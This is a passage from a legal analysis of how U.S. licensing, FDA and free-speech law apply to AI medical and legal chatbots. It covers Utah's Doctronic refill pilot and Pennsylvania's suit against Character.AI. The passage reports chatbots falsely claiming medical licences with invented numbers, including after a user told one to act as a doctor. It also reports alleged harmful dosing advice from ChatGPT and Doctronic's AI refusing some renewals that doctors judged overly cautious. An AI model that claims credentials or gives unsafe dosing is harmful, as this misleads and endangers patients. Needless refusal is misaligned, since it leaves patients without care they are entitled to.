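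The maker of a general chatbot can again argue that it sells a general tool, but that argument weakens when the company adds health features. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A regulator could respond that a person with a worrying test result would use it for those purposes anyway.

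Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition in 2016. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

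The third condition excludes software for patients. A program that lists the diagnoses that fit a set of symptoms may be exempt if it is for doctors, but not if it is for patients. The exemption is based on the assumption that someone with training will catch the software's mistakes, which a patient usually can't do.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. For instance, it said it generally would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a professional a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA can't extend the exemption to software for patients, because the statute limits it to software for professionals. But it can choose not to enforce the rules, and under a separate policy it doesn't enforce them against simple programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and say when to see a doctor.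 A chatbot that asks its own follow-up questions and gives a single answer does more than those programs do.

The FDA has done little about medical chatbots. Becker (2026), in *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*, had seen no enforcement or specific guidance by May. Cooley attributes the gap to timing and limited resources, not a lack of legal power. A company that treats the FDA's inaction as permission is therefore taking a risk.

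### One test, both or neither

The state test concerns who is doing a doctor's work, and the federal test concerns what the product is for. A product can meet one test without meeting the other. The table shows the likely results for five products.

| Product | Practice of medicine? | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that explains what blood pressure readings mean | Probably not | Probably not |
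| Chatbot that claims a medical licence but gives only general tips | Yes in many states, by holding out | Probably not |
| Program that marks possible tumours on scans for a radiologist | No, the radiologist practises | Yes |
| Program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor and shows its reasons | No, the doctor practises | No, if it meets all four conditions |
| Chatbot sold to patients to diagnose rashes and recommend treatment | Probably | Probably |

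The second product resembles the chatbot in Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies. The last product is in the most difficult position because it must satisfy two regulators separately, and FDA approval would not give the chatbot's owner a medical licence.

States have tolerated diagnostic software that the FDA has reviewed and that works within a doctor's practice. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result that no specialist has to interpret. A clinic still orders the test and deals with the result. Software that patients use without a clinic is a harder case, and Utah is now testing it.

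### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it relax existing rules for a particular product for a limited time. The agency that regulates the field has to agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up with a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The trial began in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The licensing division promises not to enforce the licensing law against Doctronic for using AI to renew prescriptions. It makes a similar promise to any clinician who relies on the AI, acts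 only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

The waiver does not give Doctronic a medical licence, change federal law or remove injured patients' right to sue. The clinician's name on the prescription may help satisfy the federal rule that a licensed practitioner must order the drug, but a doctor who never looks at the request exercises very little judgement.

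A patient starts by proving her identity and photographing her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, started other medicines or developed new conditions. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply and sends the order to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. The software is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

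The list has about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control pills. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

Physician review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would be considerably looser than the signed terms.

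Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase. The software had made recommendations but had not yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy on its own.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

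The 91% figure is more informative because second doctors saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so their answers could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The sample was small and all the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. A request for more information doesn't mean a renewal would have hurt anyone, and about three months in, the state had received no reports of serious harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system did find potential weaknesses.

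The AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of those decisions and considered the rest overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a wait, but unless the system also gets better at identifying which renewals to approve, it would approve more that it should refuse.

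Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure in each phase but sets no passing score. Utah was stricter with its second trial, in which Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the state measured agreement the same way in both trials, Doctronic would not have met either threshold, even with the 97% figure.

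### Who would pay for a mistake

While the state was waiving its rules, Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, notes that the company markets its product as an AI doctor while saying it does not practise medicine.

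In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing these terms for renewals. The office reasoned that Doctronic was "as a functional matter" exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The office, which had agreed to the waiver, was in effect applying a functional trigger. The State of Utah's slides for its medical board later listed clearer liability terms among the changes to the trial.

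Doctronic says it has insurance that covers malpractice by its AI. Courts have not worked out how to decide such claims, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", the health law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. In a letter, 11 of the board's 14 members complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision that requires somebody to check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They said patients who skip these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

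The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care, and reminded the board that its role is advisory. This was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board objected mainly to what comes after it.

In its May memo, the office took the medical objection more seriously. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her blood tests, blood pressure or hospital visits. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in the long-term conditions the trial covers. It still decided not to make access to medical records compulsory. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer patients a choice between sharing their records and having a free video visit, and let them decline both.

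The office had two good reasons. First, conventional renewals are often based on no more information, since a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Second, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people who would gain most. The office's third reason, that the drug list already left out the medicines for which full records matter most, was weaker. The list includes metformin and statins, and the memo names both among the drugs for which laboratory results are relevant.

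The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding conditions for several other drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the software would have to ask about unusual bruising, recent surgery and painkiller use, and send the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. The state reported in its slides that it had removed one drug, but did not name it in the summary of changes.

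Relations between the state and the board have since improved. In June, the national federation of state medical boards told members that it has guidance on AI as a doctor's tool but none on autonomous use, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The state and the board then set up a joint working group.

In October 2026 Utah added three trials to the programme, covering initial prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month and also has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*,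 2026).

The acne trial is a bigger legal step than it might seem, because the AI has to make the diagnosis and choose the treatment for a first prescription. When Doctronic's software renews a prescription, a human clinician has already done both. Mello had warned that approval for one use of AI in health care tends to lead quickly to much wider use, and Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months.

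The FDA could still intervene, since a state can't waive federal law. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to.

### Laws written for AI

Other states have done the opposite and passed laws about AI in particular kinds of care. These laws avoid some of the arguments about old definitions because they name the software.

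Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. The law firm Hooper Lundy calls it one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit using AI in therapeutic decisions. Under the act, companies and individuals may not offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for notes, scheduling and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or write treatment plans that they don't review. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

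Nevada's law, also from 2025, is aimed more directly at AI companies. It bars them from claiming that a system can provide professional mental health care, and from offering one specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a human did it. Mental health professionals may use AI for administrative work but not to treat patients directly. Because the second ban is limited to systems "specifically programmed" for such care, the maker of a general chatbot could argue that it was never designed as a therapist, even if thousands of people use it as one.

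Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* also lists California and Utah among the states that restrict unlicensed mental health services. A 2025 Utah law requires a mental health chatbot to tell users that it is AI and limits how its supplier can sell their health data, but does not ban such chatbots.

Delaware has the strictest law. Cooley reports that the 2026 law prohibits any "nonhuman entity" from practising medicine and bars the state from licensing one. A service like Doctronic's would have great difficulty operating there once doctors stopped approving each renewal.

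Separate laws cover insurers' use of AI. Many American health insurers pay for certain treatments only if they have agreed beforehand that the treatment is medically necessary. By August 2025, Arizona, California, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota had limited the use of AI in these decisions, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* In general, an insurer in these states may not let AI deny, delay or change care unless a qualified health professional has reviewed the case. Several of the laws also require the AI to use the individual patient's information, not just group data.

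These laws mostly let insurers use AI to approve treatment quickly. That makes sense if the worry is that insurers will use software to refuse care cheaply, since a wrongful approval costs the insurer money but doesn't leave the patient without treatment. However, state insurance laws generally can't regulate health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and those plans cover most Americans who get insurance through a job.

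An insurer's refusal to approve treatment can legally count as a medical decision. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an insurer's medical director in Arizona had refused to approve a gallbladder operation that the patient's own doctors recommended. When the state medical board took action against him, he argued that he had made an insurance decision. An appeals court held that the decision was medical and that the board could review it. By that reasoning, an insurer that lets software make the same refusal is delegating a medical decision.

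### Practitioner or product

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given software a medical licence, "whether or not we want to call it that" (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license such services formally.

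The case for treating a capable system as a practitioner is that its work is open-ended. A patient may come to it with a rash, a lump or a panic attack, and nobody can list every use in advance for a device reviewer to test. Medical licensing is designed to handle this problem by testing a new doctor's general knowledge, requiring a period of supervised work, and then allowing more independence while a board watches for misconduct. Utah's three phases loosely follow this pattern.

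A licence works partly because its holder has something to lose. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose her income and her profession, whereas software can't be deterred, so any penalty has to fall on the company. Regulators also license doctors on the assumption that the person who passed the examination will be the one treating patients next year, but a company can replace its model overnight. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as right answers. An AI might demonstrate judgment and a grasp of context in tests, but accountability requires a person or a company that answers to the patient.

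Doctronic also has a commercial reason to prefer the practitioner view. Its executives regard the AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission.

Regulating the system as a product deals better with errors that affect many patients at once. A careless doctor may harm dozens of patients before anyone notices, but a faulty rule about blood thinners could affect every user of a program on the same day. Device law was made for defects that recur across copies of a product. The FDA can require evidence before sale and reports of malfunctions afterwards, and a recall can remove a fault from every copy at once, in every state.

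Device review normally starts from a defined use. It suits Doctronic's prescription renewals, which have a fixed list of drugs, a set series of questions and an error rate that doctors can measure, but not a general chatbot that discusses any symptom. The Petrie-Flom Center essay reports that the FDA has shown interest in borrowing from licensure when it reviews devices based on generative AI. The agency would then test a system's broad competence before sale and keep the power to recall it. Such a review could show that a system is good enough to treat patients, but each state would still have to decide whether to allow it.

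## Claiming to hold a licence

When a chatbot claims to be a licensed doctor, regulators can act without deciding whether it practises medicine. The chat log preserves the claim, and a licensing board can check a licence number against its own register. A court still has to decide whether the company is responsible for the chatbot's words, and whether a claim counts if the company has labelled everything as fiction.

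### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in the state's Commonwealth Court (case 220 MD 2026). The company runs Character.AI, a website and app where people chat with AI characters. Users have created more than 18 million of these characters. The account below consists of allegations from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

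A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie. The site described her as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

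The chatbot also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a British registration. When the investigator asked if it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That figure doesn't show how many people used the character or how many of them received a false licence number. The state describes only one conversation, the investigator's.

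Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lists four kinds of conduct that are illegal for anyone but a medical doctor, unless the act makes an exception (63 P.S. § 422.10):

1. practising medicine and surgery
2. purporting to practise it
3. holding forth as authorised to practise it by using a title, such as "physician"
4. holding forth as authorised to practise it in any other way

The first requires a court to decide what medicine is. The state relies mainly on the last two, citing the title of psychiatrist and the false number. Another section of the act lets a court stop unlawful practice without proof that it injured anyone.

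The state sued the company, not the person who made Emilie. The state doesn't identify that person, though Dechert describes the character as user-created. Suing the company makes practical sense because it can change how all the characters behave, while an order against one user would affect only one character. But the state accuses the company of "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor, so the company can argue that the act forbids posing as a doctor, not hosting someone else's character.

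That reply is more convincing for the title than for the licence number. Emilie's creator presumably wrote the description, but the company's own model probably made up the number during the conversation.

Character Technologies has not commented on the lawsuit itself. In a statement reported in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), it said user-created characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. It added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that the character is not a real person and that users shouldn't rely on it for professional advice.

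The state wants an order to stop the conduct and has not asked for money. Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could use their own decades-old licensing laws in the same way, according to a prediction in TechTarget.

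### Whether a disclaimer can cure a false claim

A disclaimer is little defence against a rule that governs what an AI agent does. It matters more when the charge is holding out (claiming to hold a licence), because that charge depends on the message users receive, including the disclaimer.

The company's position is strongest when the user knows that the conversation is a story. An actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't hold himself out as one, even if his character mentions a licence. If a user asks Character.AI for a hospital drama and a fictional surgeon recites a licence number, a notice that everything is fiction is accurate. Derek Leben, who teaches AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Newsday (2026) that Character.AI may raise different ethical questions from ChatGPT or Claude because it markets itself as a role-playing site. The investigator had also created a character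 of his own to talk to others on the site, so the company could argue that both sides were playing a part.

The defence is much weaker when a user asks sincerely. Someone who describes real symptoms and then asks whether the chatbot is licensed in their state wants to know if they can rely on its answers. If the chatbot replies that it "actually" is licensed, it contradicts the notice on that point. Because the reply is more specific and comes after the notice, a user could reasonably believe it and take the notice for standard legal wording.

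The placement of the notice also matters. Character.AI puts its warning in each chat, but some competitors rely on their terms of service (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). White's news site, Spotlight PA, repeated the state's experiment on other popular companion and role-playing services. Characters on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345.

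Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced users take in such disclaimers. She co-authored a study in which doctors judged about 76% of the diagnoses from common AI models to be accurate. She said the models' error rate was more than double an average doctor's. A false licence number therefore encourages people to trust a chatbot more than its record justifies.

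Kindroid told White that its model makes up a plausible licence number to fit the role, just as it would make up a patient's history, without consulting the state's register. This is probably accurate, but it is a weak defence because the state objects to the made-up number itself. Companies can also prevent the problem, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances. A chatbot that responds to the user's question by saying it is an AI without a licence is more effective than any general notice.

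It also matters who introduced the falsehood. A Replika character first said it couldn't give medical advice, and gave a false licence number only after the tester told it to be a doctor. A user who does this in private is hardly deceived. But on a site where users share their characters, the next person may not know the character was given that instruction.

Pennsylvania may not have to prove that anyone would be deceived, because the four prohibitions don't mention deception. The company can respond that nobody "holds forth" as a doctor by saying something no reasonable person would believe. The court will have to choose between these readings if the case gets that far.

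### DoNotPay and claims about quality

In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The complaint relied on the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, not on any licensing law.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay promised its service would do a human lawyer's work but never tested whether the results were as good as a lawyer's, and that the company employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC also alleged that a feature that supposedly scanned a small business's website for legal violations was ineffective.

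DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC finalized its order in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

That last condition distinguishes the DoNotPay case from Pennsylvania's. DoNotPay made a claim about quality, which better software could make true. Emilie's claim was about legal status, and it would be false however well the chatbot performed, because good performance does not confer a Pennsylvania licence.

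### New rules on AI that claims a licence

California and New York have each tried to write this prohibition for AI, but they differ on who is responsible. The table compares their versions with Pennsylvania's older act.

| Rule | What it bans | Who is liable | Who can enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Unlicensed practice and claims to be authorised | Any unlicensed person | State medical board or a state commissioner, through the courts | In force, but untested on chatbots |
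| California's AB 489 | Terms that falsely imply a health care licence or a licensed human | Developers and deployers | Health licensing boards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's bill, original text | Substantive advice or action that would be unlicensed practice if a human did it | Deployers | People who suffer losses | Replaced in May 2026 |
| New York's bill, amended text | Knowingly permitting a chatbot to impersonate a professional | Deployers | Attorney general | Not enacted |

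California already prohibited unlicensed people from using titles that imply a health care licence. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) noted that those rules explicitly covered only individuals or corporations misrepresented as medical providers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) described the bill as a clarification of the law. If so, older statutes like Pennsylvania's may already cover chatbots, but if the bill filled a gap, Pennsylvania's law may have the same one.

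The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies existing rules on professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses terms those rules forbid in its advertising or functions. It also bans any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a popular chatbot could produce thousands of violations in a day.

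The second ban doesn't cover a product that calls itself an "AI doctor", because that name doesn't suggest a human. The first ban might cover it if a board can show that "doctor" implies a licence. In *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the California Board of Psychology has notified people in its field of the new law. AB 489 covers only health professions, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that falsely claims to be a lawyer.

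New York's bill covers lawyers, doctors, nurses, psychologists, engineers and several other professions, but not investment advisers. The original version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have gone well beyond false claims, making a chatbot's owner or deployer liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if it came from a person. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* that this would cover AI products that had never claimed credentials and had told users they were AI. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a commentary in Bloomberg Government, made a similar criticism.

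On 26 May 2026, the New York State Senate narrowed the bill to impersonation. The amended bill also drops the right of injured people to sue, although Gonzalez, its sponsor, had argued in March for letting people seek damages. Instead, the attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but this disclosure would not protect the companies from liability. Withholding that protection is easier to justify in the narrower bill, because a company is liable for a false claim and not for honest advice from a system disclosed as a machine.

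One weakness of the amended bill is that it applies only if a company "knowingly" permits the impersonation. The bill presumes that every company knows a chatbot can't lawfully practise, but not that it knows what a particular character claims. A company that never checks its characters might therefore be safer from liability than one that does, at least until somebody complains.

Second, a company is not liable if the impersonation results from a user intentionally getting around its safeguards or terms of service. Suppose a site's terms forbid characters that pose as doctors, and a user creates one like Emilie anyway. The site could argue that the exception protects it even when the character misleads thousands of other people. The wording permits this argument, though a court might reject it if the site did nothing to enforce its terms.

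The Senate sent the amended bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) has the same operative wording and had reached the stage before a final vote. Neither house appears to have passed its version, and bills from this session expire at the end of December.

A federal bill on the same subject, the CHATBOT Act (H.R. 7985), is in the House of Representatives. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

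### Agents that do the work without claiming a title

A company can comply with a holding-out rule by stopping its chatbot from claiming credentials. Users then know they are dealing with software and can decide how far to trust it, but the advice may not change.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI are about advice of this kind. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures. In the other case, David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and instructed him on doses, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He was later hospitalised with mental health problems.

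The reported allegations in both cases concern what ChatGPT did rather than any title it claimed. If they are true, a rule against false titles would not have helped either family, because a schedule for reducing a drug is just as dangerous when it comes with a disclaimer that the chatbot has no licence.

The original New York bill would have covered such advice, but it would also have made much harmless help risky to provide. Some states have accepted that tradeoff for therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

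AI agents make the gap larger because they may do their work without describing themselves to anyone. Only a rule about conduct can cover an agent that drafts a tenant's answer to an eviction suit and uploads it to the court's website without calling itself a lawyer, or one that picks a fund and sends the order to a broker without calling itself an adviser.

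## Free speech, platform immunity and federal preemption

Even when an AI agent's work counts as regulated practice under a state licensing law, the company behind the agent may be able to stop the state from enforcing that law. It could argue that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting speech. It could claim immunity under section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Or it could argue that federal law preempts, or overrides, the state law.

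### Why advice raises a free-speech question

Unlicensed legal advice, unlike unlicensed surgery, may consist entirely of speech. A state that fines someone for telling a neighbour how to answer a lawsuit therefore punishes that person for what they said.

Courts review such laws with different degrees of strictness. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the law needs only a sensible connection to a legitimate aim. Laws that restrict speech because of its topic or message normally get strict scrutiny, while content-neutral restrictions get intermediate scrutiny. Courts are less strict with a law aimed at conduct that affects speech only incidentally, though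 they disagree about how much less strict to be.

Justice Byron White tried to draw this line for the professions in 1985, in a separate opinion in *Lowe v. SEC*. The majority had avoided the constitutional question by holding that the Advisers Act didn't cover Lowe's newsletters. White, joined by two other justices, thought that the Act did cover them and that the First Amendment protected them, so he had to explain why a government can license any adviser. In his view, someone who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgement in light of that client's needs is practising a profession. The professional's words are incidental to that work, much as the words of an offer are incidental to a contract. Without such a relationship with a client, he thought, a licence requirement is a restriction on speech. For AI, his test gives much the same result as the majority's distinction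 between personal and impersonal advice.

Lower courts developed a doctrine that gave "professional speech" less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that doctrine in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics to post a notice about state-funded abortions. The Court held that speech doesn't lose protection just because a professional says it. It still allowed states to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, such as by requiring doctors to explain the risks of an operation. But it gave little guidance on how to distinguish such conduct from protected speech, and appeals courts have since reached different conclusions.

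### How appeals courts have treated licensed advice

Michael Jones, a self-taught drone photographer in North Carolina, wanted to sell aerial maps that customers could use to take measurements. The state board told him this was land surveying, which may require nine years of supervised experience for someone without a relevant degree. Judge James Wynn of the Fourth Circuit ruled for the board in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter* (2024). The court treated the licensing law as a rule about professional conduct, so the state had to show only that the restriction was "sufficiently drawn" to protect a substantial interest.

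In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit started from the opposite view of the same issue. Upsolve wanted to train volunteers, including a pastor in the South Bronx, to advise people sued over debts on how to complete New York's one-page answer form. Such suits are about a quarter of those filed in the state's courts, and defendants never respond in 70 to 90% of them. New York argued that practising law is the mental work of applying law to a client's facts, which happens before anyone speaks. The court replied that the state would presumably not pursue a volunteer who worked out the advice and kept it to himself, so the law as applied to the volunteers regulated speech.

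But the court also held that the law was content neutral, and so subject to intermediate scrutiny, because it applied equally to advice for creditors and debtors and left everyone free to publish general guides. When the case went back to the trial court, a judge found that Upsolve had no First Amendment right to run its programme (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners*, by Upsolve's lawyers McNamara and Sanz (2026), dates the dismissal to 6 March 2026.

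This is discouraging for AI companies because Upsolve's volunteers would have charged nothing, worked from a guide reviewed by outside experts and helped with only one form, whereas a general chatbot discusses any legal problem. Quest for Justice, which makes legal software for people without lawyers, joined a brief by the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026) in the case.

Ronald Hines, a disabled, retired Texas vet who answered emails about pets from around the world, often for free, did better. In one email, he explained to the owner of an injured bird why it needed a new splint and how to make one. Texas put him on probation for a year and fined him $500 because he had neither examined the animals nor visited the premises where they were kept. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), Judge Don Willett held for the Fifth Circuit that Texas had penalised Hines for communicating a message, and that its rule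 failed even intermediate scrutiny. Expert witnesses had shown that physical examinations reveal problems vets might otherwise miss, but they could not identify one animal that Hines had harmed in almost 20 years of emails. A vet could also satisfy the rule by visiting the premises without examining the animal.

*Hines* is the most useful of the three rulings for an AI company because it requires a state to prove real harm, not just a plausible risk. However, Hines already held a veterinary licence and challenged a rule about how he used it, whereas an AI company would be challenging the requirement to hold a licence. If allegations like those in the epilepsy lawsuit against OpenAI prove true, a state could also offer evidence of harm from chatbots, which Texas lacked in Hines's case.

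### What *Chiles v. Salazar* changes

*Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026, concerned a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law prohibited counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. Eight justices held that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint, and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment.

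The decision narrows the exception for professional conduct. A state can no longer rely on its law mostly regulating conduct. A court must ask whether the law restricts speech only because the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires covers flag burning. Unlicensed legal advice fits the first category poorly because the advice itself is the unlawful act. The Fourth Circuit's approach to the drone maps is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2024.

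The opinion also gave states some support, because Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's law from traditional licensing laws, which set the qualifications people need before they practise. A rule that only lawyers may give personal legal advice sets a qualification, and it applies whatever the adviser's views. But the majority did not say that every such rule is valid.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral about viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Most licensing laws are arguably of that kind. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, had hoped *Chiles* would settle whether a law that regulates conversations by their purpose can count as content neutral. It told the Court in a brief that *Upsolve* probably depended on the same issue (MI, 2026). The Court didn't have to resolve it because Colorado's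 law favored one viewpoint.

The Court also turned down four appeals about licensing and speech that spring. It declined to hear Upsolve's appeal the day before it decided *Chiles*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). On 20 April it turned down Texas's appeal in *Hines*, as Mealey's *High Court Denies Certiorari In Dispute Over Texas Internet Veterinary Practice* (2026) reports. It rejected the drone photographer's appeal and a similar one from California the same day, according to Suderman's (2026) statement for the Institute for Justice, which represented the photographer and Hines. These refusals don't endorse the rulings below, so the appeals courts' different approaches remain in place.

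Commentators disagree about how far *Chiles* reaches. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that it greatly reduces the power to limit what professionals say. A critic on SCOTUSblog asks whether a state could still prohibit therapists from advising patients to kill themselves. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, objected to Kagan's distinction. She argued that licensing boards decide how professionals practise as well as who may practise, and that a standard of care always favours one view of good treatment over others.

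Gorsuch answered that malpractice suits remain available, because a patient must prove that bad care caused an injury. If courts apply that reasoning to AI, a state would be freer to make companies pay damages for harmful advice than to forbid particular advice in advance.

The trade group NetChoice argues that, under *Chiles*, legislatures cannot treat limits on what AI systems recommend as the regulation of business conduct. That is right for a law that forbids chatbots to express one side of a dispute, but it goes too far for a law like Illinois's ban on AI therapy, which applies whatever the chatbot recommends. Illinois would still have to explain why it restricts software in particular.

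### Whose speech an AI's answer is

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a chatbot's answer is protected speech. A model has no recognised First Amendment rights, so the company has to claim the answer as its own speech or rely on the user's right to receive information.

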